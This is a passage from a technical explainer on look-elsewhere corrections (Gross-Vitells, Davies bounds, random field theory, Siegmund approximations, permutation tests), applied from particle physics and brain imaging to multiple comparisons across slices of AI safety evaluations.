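which is roughly the number of positions that the data can tell apart. Bayer and Seljak use N as the trials factor and calculate the global p-value as 1 − e^(−N × local p-value). This is what Šidák's formula becomes when one divides the range into ever smaller pieces. The data locate a higher peak more precisely, so σₘ shrinks and N grows in proportion to the significance, as in the Gross-Vitells approximation.

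Bayer and Seljak tested the method on 100,000 simulated datasets without a signal, varying the length of the range, the width of the bump and the number of search dimensions from one to three. The p-values followed the predicted distribution closely. Bayer and Seljak also searched data from the Planck satellite for oscillations left over from the early universe. The best candidate had a local significance of about four sigma but a global p-value of 0.20, compared with 0.13 from an earlier method.

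The main weakness is that the method uses the width of one observed peak to represent the whole range. In the simulated search by Grosso and colleagues, the average factor agreed with the Gross-Vitells estimate to within 1%, but the factors for individual datasets differed by about 20%. At the level of a discovery, a 20% difference changes the global significance by less than 0.1 sigma. The method also uses the bump's observed height to set the prior for that height, which Bayer and Seljak acknowledge a strict Bayesian might reject.

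### What the methods assume

The search parameter must have a natural order or, in two dimensions, a natural arrangement of neighbouring points. An upcrossing is a rise between one mass and the next, so shuffling the masses would change the number of upcrossings without changing the evidence.

The correction also requires knowing the distribution of the test statistic at each fixed point, because both the local p-value and the extrapolation from c₀ to c depend on it. The usual bell-curve theory requires plenty of data. Algeri and colleagues tested the Gross-Vitells method on two simulated searches with 10 to 500 events, and the false-alarm rate at a three-sigma threshold was consistent with the intended rate throughout. Other models may need more data. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the earlier results to linear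 models with noise of unknown size.

The curve also has to be smooth enough for its upcrossings to be counted. A jagged curve can cross the same level many times within a tiny interval, so the count keeps rising as the scan gets finer. A computer calculates q only at separate masses, so even for a smooth curve, these must be close enough together to catch the upcrossings of c₀.

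## How the continuous correction behaves on a finite grid

In practice, physicists test a list of separate masses. Treating the range as continuous makes little difference if the list is fine enough. With a coarse list, the correction for a continuous range can be too lenient or too strict, depending on whether the search also covers the masses between the listed ones. The 120 cells of the evaluation grid would be an extreme case of a coarse list if they were independent.

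### Two trials factors

Suppose a physicist tests N masses and the highest value of the test statistic q among them is c. Grosso and colleagues distinguish two trials factors. The grid's trials factor is the chance that at least one of the N tests would reach c if there were no particle, divided by the local p-value. It never exceeds N, by Bonferroni's argument. The continuous search's trials factor is the limit of the grid's factor as the physicist tests more and more masses in the same range. It is never smaller than the grid's factor, because the highest point on the whole curve of q is at least as high as the highest point on the grid.

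The grid's factor is correct if the physicist fixed the list of masses in advance and would have reported only results at those masses. If the fit can move the bump to any mass, the continuous factor is correct. A coarse scan followed by a search for a higher value of q near the most promising mass falls between these two cases. The grid's factor is too small for it, and the continuous factor is a safe choice.

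Some searches are continuous in one direction and coarse in another. In searches for long-lived particles, physicists often scan the mass finely but test only a few decay lengths, because simulating each one takes a lot of computation. Grosso and colleagues note that the decay lengths contribute a factor between 1 and the number tested. They describe the combined correction as an open problem, although simulating the entire search always gives an answer.

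The two factors are nearly equal on a fine grid. Grosso and colleagues measured both in their simulated search (range 10, template width ω = 0.2) by scanning the same datasets with 100 masses, spaced about ω/2 apart, and with 350 masses, about ω/7 apart. At a local significance of 3.2 sigma (c = 10), they found these trials factors:

| Method | 100 masses | 350 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of datasets that reach c on the grid | 47.8 | 50.2 |
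| Davies' bound, counting upcrossings at c itself | 48.4 | 50.8 |
| Gross-Vitells recipe, starting from c₀ = 0.5 | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Bonferroni | 100 | 350 |

The first row gives the grid's own trials factor, which was about 5% lower on the coarser grid because some narrow peaks fell between the masses. The Gross-Vitells estimate changed by only 1% because it estimates the continuous factor on both grids. The estimate is therefore about 8% too high for an analysis that uses only the 100 masses. This difference matters little in practice. With a local p-value of 0.00078, the global p-value is 0.037 using the grid's own factor and 0.040 using the Gross-Vitells estimate.

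Bonferroni's correction gives 0.078 on the coarser grid and 0.27 on the finer one, although the finer grid covers the same range and adds almost no new chances for a fluke. On a fine grid, the number of points tested, N, depends mostly on how much computing the physicist chose to do.

### What falls between the grid points

A count on a grid misses an upcrossing when the curve rises above the level and falls back between two neighboring grid points, or dips below it and returns. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, measured this loss on a million simulated random curves. The value at each point followed a normal distribution, and the correlation between two points at distance d was exp(−d²/a²), where a is the correlation length. They counted upcrossings of the level 0.2 sigma on grids of different spacing and compared the averages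 with the exact value for a continuous curve. The counts became too low once the spacing exceeded about a third of the correlation length.

The size of the loss is easy to calculate for upcrossings of zero, which is close to the level they used. If the values at two neighbouring grid points have correlation r, the first is below zero and the second above it with probability arccos(r)/2π. The continuous curve has on average √2 · d/(2πa) upcrossings in a step of length d. Dividing one by the other gives the share that the grid catches:

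| Spacing in correlation lengths | Correlation between neighbours | Share of upcrossings counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 1/2 | 0.78 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 55% |

Simulations by Grosso and colleagues are consistent with this. Their correlation length is 2ω, and at a spacing of ω, or half a correlation length, the recipe came within 5% of its fine-grid value. When they started from a higher level, c₀ = 7.5, they needed a finer spacing of about 0.6ω, because the curve stays above a higher level for shorter stretches.

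A coarse grid also misses the tips of peaks. Near a high peak, the curve has roughly the same shape as the correlation function, so the observed height at distance d from the top is about exp(−d²/a²) times the true height. If a five-sigma peak lies halfway between two masses on the grid, the physicist sees about 4.7 sigma when the spacing is half a correlation length and 3.9 sigma when it is a full correlation length. The signal from a real particle whose mass is not on the grid is reduced in the same way, so a coarse grid makes real signals harder to find.

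Ananiev and Read point out that a finite grid affects the result in two ways. Missing upcrossings makes the estimated global p-value too small, while missing the tip of the observed peak makes the local p-value too large. These errors need not cancel, and Ananiev and Read recommend a grid with at least a handful of points on each peak.

### Extrapolating from independent points

The Gross-Vitells recipe makes a different error when the grid points are so far apart that their tests are independent. Grosso and colleagues calculate the size of this error for a search that counts only excesses. At any one point, q has a 24% chance of reaching the low level c₀ = 0.5. The chance that one point is below this level and the next is at or above it is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 18%. Extrapolating to c = 10 multiplies this by e^(−(10 − 0.5)/2) = 0.0087, which gives 0.00158 per step. This is about twice the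 local p-value of 0.00078, the true chance that a point reaches c = 10. With N points, the estimated trials factor is therefore about 1 + 2N.

For 120 independent cells, the recipe would give a trials factor of about 241. The correct factor can't exceed 120, and is 115 by Šidák's formula. At 3.2 sigma, the recipe would give a global p-value of 0.19, when the correct value is 0.09.

The extrapolation fails because the recipe's scaling is based on a smooth curve, where peaks narrow towards the top and this narrowing makes the trials factor grow with the significance. Among independent points, a high value is almost always a single isolated point, which can't get any narrower, so the recipe adds growth that doesn't occur. The error therefore increases with the significance. The estimate per step is 1.9 times the local p-value at three sigma, 2.5 times at four and 3.0 times at five.

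The error also depends on the details of the search. If the evaluator counts gaps in favour of either model, the same calculation at c = 10 gives a factor of about 165 for 120 cells. Starting the excess-only search from c₀ = 7.5 reduces the overestimate from about 100% to about 13%, because the extrapolation is much shorter. But few simulated datasets reach that level, so the recipe loses much of the saving in computation that made it attractive.

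A coarse grid makes the recipe count fewer upcrossings than the continuous curve has, yet the resulting trials factor can still be too large for the grid itself. Suppose a physicist scans the range used by Grosso and colleagues at only 14 masses. These are almost four template widths apart, so the tests are nearly independent, and the grid's own trials factor is just under 14. The continuous factor is still about 50. The recipe gives about 27, which is nearly twice the right value if the physicist reports only those 14 masses and about half the right value if the fit can choose any mass.

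If only the grid matters, a simple remedy for the overestimate is to use Bonferroni's correction whenever it gives the smaller global p-value. Algeri and colleagues recommend a sequential procedure of this kind, partly because Bonferroni needs no simulations. They show that their procedure is valid even though it chooses the correction after seeing the result, which is usually a way to cheat. Both corrections give upper limits on the same global p-value, and the smaller of two valid upper limits is also valid.

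### The good-lattice condition in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have long had the same problem in three dimensions. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in a grid of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a response to a task. Before testing, they usually smooth the images by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which reduces noise and makes nearby tests more similar. To correct for the search, they can treat the map of test statistics as a continuous surface and use random field theory, which relies on the Euler characteristic, as the correction in the search for neutrino sources does.

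The continuous correction requires the highest value on the grid to be approximately equal to the highest value of the underlying continuous map. Telschow and Davenport (2023), in *Precise FWER Control for Gaussian Related Fields*, call this the good-lattice assumption and explain what happens when it fails. The highest voxel can never exceed the highest point of the continuous map, so if the continuous map would exceed a threshold 5% of the time, the voxels exceed it less often. The false-alarm rate stays below 5%, but the study misses more real responses than it needs to.

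Tierney, Clark and Carmichael (2016), in *Is Bonferroni correction more sensitive than Random Field Theory*, estimated how often this happens. They treated the assumption as violated when random field theory gave a higher threshold than Bonferroni's correction for the number of voxels. They calculated both thresholds for a 1.4-litre brain, varying the voxel size, the amount of data and the smoothness, which is the width of a blob at half its height. With 3 mm voxels and plenty of data, the smoothness had to be about 3.5 times the voxel size before random field theory gave the lower threshold. Smaller voxels or fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom (a measure of the amount of data) required more smoothing.

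Tierney and colleagues compared this requirement with 137 studies published in two imaging journals over about eight weeks. On average, researchers had applied a smoothing width of only twice the voxel size. Images already have some smoothness before this step, but the studies did not report it, so Tierney and colleagues estimated it from 53 scans of epilepsy patients. In those scans, the final smoothness was typically 1.36 times the applied width. At that ratio, they estimated that 82% of the studies were not smooth enough for random field theory to beat Bonferroni. The estimate was 89% with a low value of the ratio and 49% with a high one. These percentages describe only the smoothness of the data, and about half of the studies had used a corrected parametric method such as random field theory.

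SPM, a widely used program for analysing brain scans, already uses whichever threshold is less strict, the continuous correction's or Bonferroni's. This helps, but Bonferroni's correction is itself too strict when neighbouring voxels are correlated. At intermediate smoothness, neither threshold is close to the best one.

Telschow and Davenport address the problem by searching the continuous map that random field theory describes, so that the search fits the correction. Smoothing calculates a weighted average of the voxels around a point, and that point need not be the centre of a voxel. The same weights therefore define the smoothed map everywhere, and a computer can look for its highest point between voxels. This also recovers the tips of peaks that the grid would have missed. The method needs a smoothing step that makes sense for the data, and a significant point shows only that there is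 a response somewhere among the voxels averaged at that point.

### Counting local maxima on the grid

Another approach keeps the grid and corrects for exactly the points on it. If any point on a grid exceeds a threshold u, then the highest point does, and the highest point is also higher than its neighbours. So at least one point is a discrete local maximum above u. The probability of this is no more than the expected number of such points:

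global p-value ≤ sum over grid points of P(the value exceeds u and exceeds all neighbouring values).

Each term is at most the local p-value, so the sum never exceeds Bonferroni's limit. When neighbours are strongly correlated, the sum is much smaller, because a high point usually has another high point beside it and only one of them can be the local maximum. When the points are independent, a point above a high threshold is nearly always higher than its neighbours, so the sum nearly equals Bonferroni's limit. For 120 independent cells at 3.2 sigma, the sum gives a trials factor of 120, compared with 241 from the Gross-Vitells recipe.

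On a line, counting upcrossings of u on the grid works in the same way:

global p-value ≤ local p-value + sum over steps of P(one value is below u and the next is at or above u).

This is Davies' bound without the extrapolation, and each term depends only on the correlation between two neighbours. For the 100 masses in the simulated search, the correlation function from Grosso and colleagues gives a trials factor of about 46. The true figure was 47.8, and much of the difference comes from simplifications in that function, which ignores the background fit. Counting local maxima is more useful on a map or a brain scan, where there is no single direction in which to count a rise.

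Worsley in 2005 and Taylor and colleagues in 2007 used local maxima to derive formulas for brain images. Lin, Schwartzman and Davenport (2025) point out in *Peak Inference for Gaussian Random Fields on a Lattice* that these formulas apply only to a narrow class of smoothed noise, in which the correlation is a product of one factor for each axis. They also note that the formulas compare a voxel only with its neighbours along the axes, or, in three dimensions, 6 of the 26 voxels that touch it.

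Lin and colleagues replace the formulas with a small simulation. They draw random values for one voxel and all its neighbours, with the correlations found in the data, and keep the draw only if the central value is the highest. They repeat this until they have many peaks, usually at least a million, and use them to estimate how high a peak tends to be when there is no real response. A researcher can then calculate a p-value for each observed peak. Each p-value is for a single peak, so a search over many peaks still needs a correction for their number.

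Lin and colleagues compared their method with the continuous theory on simulated two-dimensional images, using true p-values between 0.001 and 0.05. The continuous theory's p-values were on average about twice the true values at a smoothness of 0.7 voxels, 36% too large at 2 voxels, 10% too large at 3.6 voxels, and about right from 6.7 voxels upwards. Their simulation method was within 4% of the true values throughout. The older formulas gave p-values that were 20% to 45% too small, because the peaks in this test also had to exceed their diagonal neighbours.

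The new method works less well on very smooth images if the researcher estimates the correlations from the data. Lin and colleagues recommend using estimated correlations only when the correlation between neighbouring voxels is below 0.97. Above that level, the continuous theory is accurate anyway.

### Smooth and rough curves

So far, a finer grid has always brought the search closer to the continuous one. Whether the counts of peaks and upcrossings also converge as the grid gets finer depends on how smooth the random curve is. Cheng and Ginos (2026), in *Local Maxima of Discrete Gaussian Processes*, prove exactly when the expected number of peaks converges. Their result covers random curves that are normally distributed at each point and have the same correlation function everywhere.

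One can think of such a curve as a mixture of waves with different frequencies. As the grid gets finer, the expected number of peaks on any interval approaches a finite limit if the average fourth power of the frequency is finite, and grows without limit otherwise. That average is finite exactly when the correlation function has a finite fourth derivative at zero distance.

The correlation function in the simulated search by Grosso and colleagues is smooth in this sense. On their range of 10, the formula gives an expected 9.7 peaks, and a finer grid only locates them more precisely. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a standard example of a rough curve, with correlation e^(−d) at distance d in suitable units. On a fine grid, the curve's steps to the left and right of a point are nearly independent, and each goes down about half the time, so roughly a quarter of grid points are peaks. Making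 the grid a hundred times finer therefore produces about a hundred times as many peaks.

The condition for a finite number of upcrossings is weaker, requiring only a finite average squared frequency, or equivalently a finite second derivative of the correlation function at zero distance. Davies' formula for the expected number of upcrossings uses the same derivative with its sign reversed. The arccos formula for upcrossings of zero shows why the derivative must be finite. If the correlation function has a rounded top, so that r ≈ 1 − λd²/2 for small d, then arccos(r) ≈ √λ · d. Halving the spacing doubles the number of steps but halves the chance of an upcrossing in each, so the total approaches √λ/(2π) per unit of length. If the function instead comes to a sharp point, with r ≈ 1 − λd, then arccos(r) ≈ √(2λd). Halving the spacing then reduces the chance per step only by a factor of √2, so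 the total keeps growing.

Some curves satisfy the weaker condition but not the stronger one:

| Correlation function at zero distance | Upcrossings as the grid gets finer | Peaks as the grid gets finer |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth derivative finite | Finite | Finite |
| Second derivative finite, fourth infinite | Finite | Unbounded |
| Second derivative infinite | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The Gross-Vitells recipe counts upcrossings, so it can still work for curves in the middle row. For those curves, Cheng and Ginos prove that the expected number of peaks above any fixed threshold also grows without bound as the grid gets finer, which makes the limit based on local maxima less useful on very fine grids. For a given grid, they recommend the exact distribution of peak heights, which on a line depends only on the correlations between a point and its two neighbours. The limiting distribution can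 be a poor substitute. For one borderline curve at a spacing of 0.01, the exact chance that a peak exceeds three sigma was nearly twice the limiting value.

A simple search can produce a rough curve. Suppose a physicist slides a window of fixed width along the mass range and compares the number of collisions inside it with the expected background. If the background is flat, two windows that overlap by 90% share 90% of their expected collisions, so their counts have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation falls linearly as the windows move apart, so its graph has a sharp peak at zero distance. The expected number of upcrossings of zero per window width is about 0.7 with steps of a tenth of the window's width and rises to about 7 with steps of a thousandth, provided there are enough collisions for such small steps to change the count.

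Extrapolating from the second count would give a correction about ten times as large as extrapolating from the first, even though the physicist searched the same range with the same window. The true trials factor changes much less, because the extra upcrossings cluster tightly around the same fluctuations. The physicist can avoid the problem by using a template with soft edges, such as a bell-shaped bump, or by simulating the whole search many times and recording the highest value from each simulation.

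## Which evaluation choices act like a continuous parameter

An evaluator can search over languages, harm categories, prompt lengths, pass thresholds or sampling temperatures. The continuous correction suits such a search only if the values have a natural order and the noise in the gap varies smoothly along it. Noise here means the part of a gap that would change if the evaluator drew new items of the same kind. Languages have no natural order, so the correction doesn't suit a search over them. Length cut-offs have a natural order and look continuous, but the noise usually doesn't vary smoothly from one cut-off to the next.

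### Scores that rise and fall together

Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in coding too, so across many models the scores on the two slices might have a correlation of 0.9. This correlation reflects real differences in ability between models, and it doesn't reduce the correction needed for searching both slices. When an evaluator compares models A and B, the models are fixed and chance enters through the items. New mathematics items would shift the mathematics gap between A and B a little but leave the coding gap unchanged, so the noise in the two gaps is independent.

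Confusing the two correlations can set the threshold too low. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 categories with separate items and uses a correlation of 0.9 in the one-factor formula. The one-sided threshold would be about 2.10 standard errors, compared with 2.64 for Bonferroni. Because the noise is actually independent across categories, the family-wise error rate would be about 19% instead of 5%.

Slices with separate items can still share a little noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* gives reading passages and multi-turn conversations as examples of groups of questions with related results. If questions about one passage fall into different slices, the gaps on those slices are correlated. Subtracting the overall gap from each slice's gap, to find where a model is unusually weak, creates a small negative correlation between slices. With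 K equal slices, this correlation is −1/(K − 1), or −0.09 for 12 categories. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid in both cases.

### Translated prompts and the reordering test

Translated copies of the same prompts share noise, though less than one might expect. A prompt that is hard for both models lowers both scores, but this effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Some shared noise remains because a prompt on which the models score differently in one language tends to produce a difference in another.

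The discordant pairs show how strong that tendency is. Suppose a set of 50 prompts produces 15 discordant pairs in Korean and 15 in Japanese. Six prompts favour the same model in both languages, and none favours one model in Korean and the other in Japanese. If neither language has a real gap, the estimated correlation between the two gaps is 6/√(15 × 15) = 0.4. Each prompt that favoured different models in the two languages would subtract 1 from the numerator.

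This correlation reduces the correction needed for the search, but it doesn't make a list of languages equivalent to a scan over a continuous parameter. Shuffling the list is a simple check, since it can change the number of upcrossings but leaves the largest gap and its global p-value the same.

When a count of upcrossings is used to correct for a search across languages, the global p-value depends on the order in which the languages are listed. For example, Danish and Norwegian, Spanish and Portuguese, and Hindi and Urdu form three related pairs. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.8 within a pair and 0.2 between languages from different pairs, the arccos formula gives an expected 0.74 upcrossings of zero when related languages are listed side by side, and 1.09 when every pair is separated. For a three-sigma gap in one direction, extrapolating from these counts gives global p-values of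 0.0096 and 0.0135 for the same evidence. Both are above the Bonferroni upper bound of 0.0081.

Counting upcrossings at the observed level, without extrapolating, gives a valid upper limit on the global p-value for any order of the languages, as long as the evaluator fixes the order without looking at the gaps. This limit never exceeds Bonferroni's, and it is usually lowest when similar languages are next to each other.

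### The correlation between overlapping slices

Slices can also share items. A question can belong to both "medical" and "long prompts", and every prompt under 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is also under 32,000. How much two slices overlap determines how correlated their scores are.

Let slice S have n_S items, slice T have n_T, and let m items belong to both. For each item, take the difference between the two models' scores. Suppose these differences are independent from item to item and all have variance v. The gap on S is the average of n_S differences, so its variance is v/n_S, and the variance of the gap on T is v/n_T. In the covariance, only the shared items contribute. Each adds v/(n_S n_T), for a total of mv/(n_S n_T). Dividing by the square root of the product of the variances gives

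correlation = m / √(n_S × n_T).

Suppose 900 items have contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and 400 of these have contexts of up to 8,000. The larger slice contains all 400 items in the smaller one, so the correlation between the slices is 400/√(400 × 900) = 0.67. For nested slices, the correlation is the square root of the ratio of the smaller size to the larger. Two slices of 400 items each that share 100 items have a correlation of only 0.25.

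If the models disagree more often on some items than on others, the equal-variance assumption fails. For pass-or-fail scores, the evaluator can instead count discordant pairs, which are the items that exactly one model passes. If the 400 shorter items contain 120 discordant pairs and all 900 items contain 180, the correlation is √(120/180) = 0.82.

### Why hard cut-offs give a rough curve

An evaluator who can choose the context-length cut-off may try many and report the one with the largest gap. The cut-offs have a natural order, and neighbouring ones share nearly all their items, so this search resembles a physicist's scan over possible particle masses. The two searches differ in how the correlation between results falls over short distances.

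If one slice has n items and the next smaller one has k fewer, their correlation is √(1 − k/n), or about 1 − k/(2n) for small k. Near k = 0 the correlation falls linearly from 1, so its graph has the sharp point that produces a rough curve. Because the correlation depends only on the ratio of the two sizes, the natural scale for the search is the logarithm of the number of items. On that scale the correlation at distance d is e^(−d/2), which makes the curve an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the standard example of a rough curve.

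A sliding window with hard edges, such as the 100 items closest to a given length, gives a rough curve, as it does over a mass range. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums*, show that two windows of L items, shifted by k, have a correlation of 1 − k/L while they overlap. *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives* (2014) uses overlap in the same way for rectangles, which in an evaluation could be ranges of both length and difficulty. It treats sharp-edged rectangles as the hardest case for the scans it considers.

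The number of upcrossings then depends on how finely the evaluator varies the cut-off. For slices of 100 to 900 items, nine cut-offs evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale give an expected 0.65 upcrossings of zero, while using every item as a cut-off gives 6.4. On a benchmark ten times as large, with slices of 1,000 to 9,000 items, using every item gives 20, although the search covers the same range of proportions. Davies' bound remains valid in each case, but it grows indefinitely as items are added, so it has no useful continuous limit.

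No real benchmark reaches that limit. Moving a cut-off changes the slice only when it passes an item, so 900 items allow at most 900 non-empty cumulative slices, and fewer if some items have equal lengths. Bonferroni's correction is therefore always available. For the 801 slices with at least 100 items, it requires a gap of 4.0 standard errors in either direction, which is far stricter than necessary because most of these slices are nearly identical.

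### Corrections for rough searches

David Siegmund and other statisticians developed approximations for such curves while studying repeated tests on growing datasets. For cumulative slices with n₀ to n₁ items, the chance that the gap reaches b standard errors in either direction at some cut-off is approximately

global p-value ≈ φ(b) × [(b − 1/b) × ln(n₁/n₀) + 4/b],

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The formula uses the ratio of the largest slice to the smallest, not the number of cut-offs. For 100 to 900 items, it gives a 5% threshold of 2.83 standard errors. The 801 cut-offs therefore cost about as much as 11 independent tests.

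The same mathematics applies when an evaluator watches the results come in and stops once the gap looks significant. The first 100 results are nested in the first 200, just as short prompts are nested in a slice that also includes longer ones. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect and note that the largest significance grows extremely slowly with the amount of data. Checking after every item from the 100th to the 900th again requires a threshold of about 2.83. An evaluator who plans only a few checks can use methods from clinical trials to set a separate threshold for each one in advance.

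In a related search, an evaluator chooses the length at which prompts count as "long" by comparing a model's scores on the items above and below each possible cut-off. Medical researchers do this when they divide patients by the level of a tumour marker. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes the usual procedure, which is to test every observed value as a cut-off, choose the one with the smallest p-value and report that p-value. Altman calls the method unsatisfactory and complains that it keeps appearing in cancer journals.

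*Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis* credits the approach to Miller and Siegmund, who also provided a correction. If the smaller group must contain at least a share ε of the items, the formula above applies with ln(n₁/n₀) replaced by 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε). *PrognoScan*, a paper on a database linking gene activity to patient survival, corrects its p-values with ε = 0.1. With this ε, a smallest p-value of 0.05 becomes about 0.49, and 0.01 becomes 0.16. An evaluator would need a smallest p-value of about 0.002 to reach a global p-value of 0.05.

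For sliding windows, Noonan and Zhigljavsky start from the exact formula for a continuous curve and use an idea of Siegmund's to adjust it for separate steps. The adjustment is needed because a curve that moves in steps jumps over a threshold instead of touching it first. For a random walk, the average overshoot is about 0.58 times the standard deviation of one step. Raising the threshold in the continuous formula by a similar amount gives approximately the right probability for the stepped curve. In tests against 100,000 simulated sequences at a time, they found the adjusted formula very accurate even for short windows. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (2019) develops the adjustment further for scans one or more whole window lengths long.

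The next table applies their formula to a window that covers half the items and moves one item at a time from one end to the other. The largest gap is three sigma, which gives a one-sided local p-value of 0.00135.

| Items in window | Items in benchmark | Bonferroni | Extrapolation from upcrossings of zero | Adjusted moving-window formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
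| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The search is essentially the same in all three rows, and the last column hardly changes. But the upcrossing estimate is twice the correct value in the first row and about 16 times the correct value in the last.

### Soft edges

The roughness comes from items entering and leaving a slice all at once. An evaluator can avoid it by giving each item a weight that rises and falls gradually with its distance from the chosen length. The gap becomes a weighted average, and the correlation between two positions is

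correlation = Σ wᵢwᵢ′ / √(Σ wᵢ² × Σ wᵢ′²),

where wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the weights of item i at the two positions. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the overlap formula again. Bell-shaped weights of width ω lead to the correlation exp(−d²/4ω²) that Grosso and colleagues derive for a physicist's template. They show that it holds exactly even if the background rises or falls exponentially, and the same algebra applies if long prompts are exponentially rarer than short ones.

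With such weights, the evaluator can scan lengths continuously even though the benchmark has a finite number of items. Suppose the prompts span seven doublings, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the weights are half a doubling wide. At three sigma, the approximation for narrow templates gives a trials factor of 1 + 0.93 × 7/0.5, or about 14. The bell-curve theory still applies only if there are enough items under the weights at every position, which may be difficult to achieve at the longest lengths.

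A straight ramp from 0 to 1 also keeps the expected number of upcrossings finite, but it leaves corners in the weights, so the number of small peaks can grow without limit as more items are added. Cheng and Ginos describe this intermediate case.

With soft edges, the result describes performance around 32,000 tokens rather than the pass rate on a slice with exact limits. The evaluator also has to fix the width in advance or include the choice of width in the search.

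### Pass thresholds and temperatures

Some evaluations have another model score each response from 0 to 100 and count the response as a pass if its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold slightly changes the result only for the few responses that score between the old and new thresholds. Their number is roughly proportional to the size of the change, so the correlation between results at the two thresholds again falls linearly as the change grows, and the curve is rough. Comparing the models' average scores instead of their pass rates removes the need to search for a threshold.

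Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, is a continuous setting, but the measured gap does not change smoothly with it. An evaluator who moves from a temperature of 0.70 to 0.71 normally generates new answers to the same items, which adds fresh randomness. If item choice accounts for 60% of the variance in the gap and answer sampling for 40%, the gaps measured at two almost identical temperatures have a correlation of only 0.6. Each additional temperature therefore adds another chance of finding a large gap by luck, even when the step is small.

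Generating four answers per item at each temperature and averaging them would cut the sampling part of the variance to a quarter and raise the correlation to 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. The correlation would still not approach 1 as the temperatures moved closer together. The simplest safe correction is to treat the temperatures tried as a fixed list and apply Holm's procedure.

### Languages crossed with context length

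A search may combine an unordered choice with an ordered one, for example by scanning context length separately in ten languages. This raises the same open problem as scanning mass finely at a few decay lengths. Grosso and colleagues solve a simpler case, in which a particle can decay in six ways and each way has its own data.

Grosso and colleagues first correct each of the six mass scans with the Gross-Vitells recipe, then apply Bonferroni or Šidák to the six results. They simulated 5,000 experiments in which three of the six datasets contained a signal. With only the first correction, at the 5% level, they found a false signal in at least one of the other three datasets in 15% of the experiments. Adding Bonferroni reduced this to 2.5%. Most of the total correction came from the mass scan. Its trials factor was about 100 for one of the strong signals, compared with 6 for the number of datasets.

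This method applies directly to languages with separately written prompts. Suppose an evaluator uses soft-edged weights to scan the seven doublings of length in each of ten languages, and the most extreme point has a local p-value of 0.0001. At that significance, the trials factor for one language is about 17, so the global p-value within that language is about 0.0017. Multiplying by ten gives about 0.017 for the whole search.

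If the prompts are translations, 0.017 is still a safe upper limit, because the Bonferroni correction is valid for any correlation between languages. The lower limit is 0.0017, which would apply if all ten languages produced identical curves. The open problem is where the answer lies between these limits.

The overlap formula gives a correlation for every pair of points in the search. Suppose the evaluator assigns each prompt and its translations to a length slice by the length of the original. If the item-level differences between the models have correlation r between two languages, the gaps on slice S in one and slice T in the other have correlation r × m/√(n_S × n_T). For slices with soft edges, the weighted formula replaces the overlap. Ananiev and Read estimate a table of these correlations for a mass scan, then draw random curves from it and record how often they exceed the observed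 peak. Their sampling step doesn't require smoothness or a natural order, so it also works for hard cut-offs, overlapping topics and mixed grids, provided the gaps are approximately normal.

A formula may also be possible for some mixed searches, where the test statistic varies smoothly with only some of the parameters. *Scanning a Poisson Random Field for Local Signals* (2014) derives approximations for such searches. When the statistic varies smoothly with just one parameter, it derives a related approximation from upcrossings.

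### Common choices and their corrections

The table assumes that the evaluator reports the largest gap found. "Simulation" means drawing random gaps with the correct correlations and recording the largest.

| Evaluation choice | Correlation of the noise | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects, harm categories or languages with separate items | Close to 0 | Holm, or Šidák for the largest gap |
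| Translated prompts, or several prompt formats for the same items | Usually positive, with no natural order | Holm, or simulation for a less strict threshold |
| Several languages compared with English | 1/2 if the scores are equally variable and equally correlated | Dunnett |
| Overlapping topics or tags | Shared items divided by the square root of the product of the slice sizes | Holm or simulation |
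| Cumulative length cut-offs, or repeated checks during a run | Square root of the smaller size divided by the larger; rough | Siegmund's approximation |
| Dividing line between "short" and "long" | Falls in a straight line at short distances; rough | Miller and Siegmund's correction |
| Sliding length window with hard edges | 1 − k/L for windows of L items shifted by k; rough | Moving-window formula |
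| Length scan with soft-edged weights | Smooth | Gross-Vitells |
| Pass threshold on a judge's score | Falls in a straight line at short distances; rough | Simulation, or average scores instead of pass rates |
| Temperature with newly generated answers | Below 1 even for neighbouring settings | Holm |
| Language crossed with a soft-edged length scan | Smooth along length, with no natural order across languages | Gross-Vitells within each language, then Bonferroni; or simulation of the whole grid |

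## Calibrating the whole search by resampling

The corrections so far depend on how the noise in different slices is related. An evaluator who is unsure about this can instead repeat the whole search many times on data with no real gaps. The share of repetitions with a result at least as extreme as the one from the original search estimates the global p-value.

Choudalakis explains in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter* why this works for any search. The smallest local p-value in a search is itself a test statistic, so repeating the search on fake data shows how small it tends to get by chance. This holds for any number of tests, however strongly correlated, provided the analyst fixes the set of tests in advance.

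Physicists usually generate the fake data from a simulation of known physics. Evaluators have no comparable simulation of how two equally safe models would answer, but they can use their existing results to make data with no true difference between the models.

### Swapping the two models' labels

The 120-cell example has 600 different prompts, each in ten languages. If models A and B are equally safe, it is a matter of chance which set of results for a prompt belongs to A and which to B. The evaluator can therefore proceed as follows:

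1. In each cell, subtract the number of discordant pairs that favour B from the number that favour A, and divide by the square root of their total. Record the largest value in either direction.
2. Toss a coin for each of the 600 prompts. On heads, swap the results of A and B for that prompt in all ten languages.
3. Recalculate all 120 cells and record the largest value again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, starting from the original data each time.
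5. Count the repetitions in which the largest value was at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,001.

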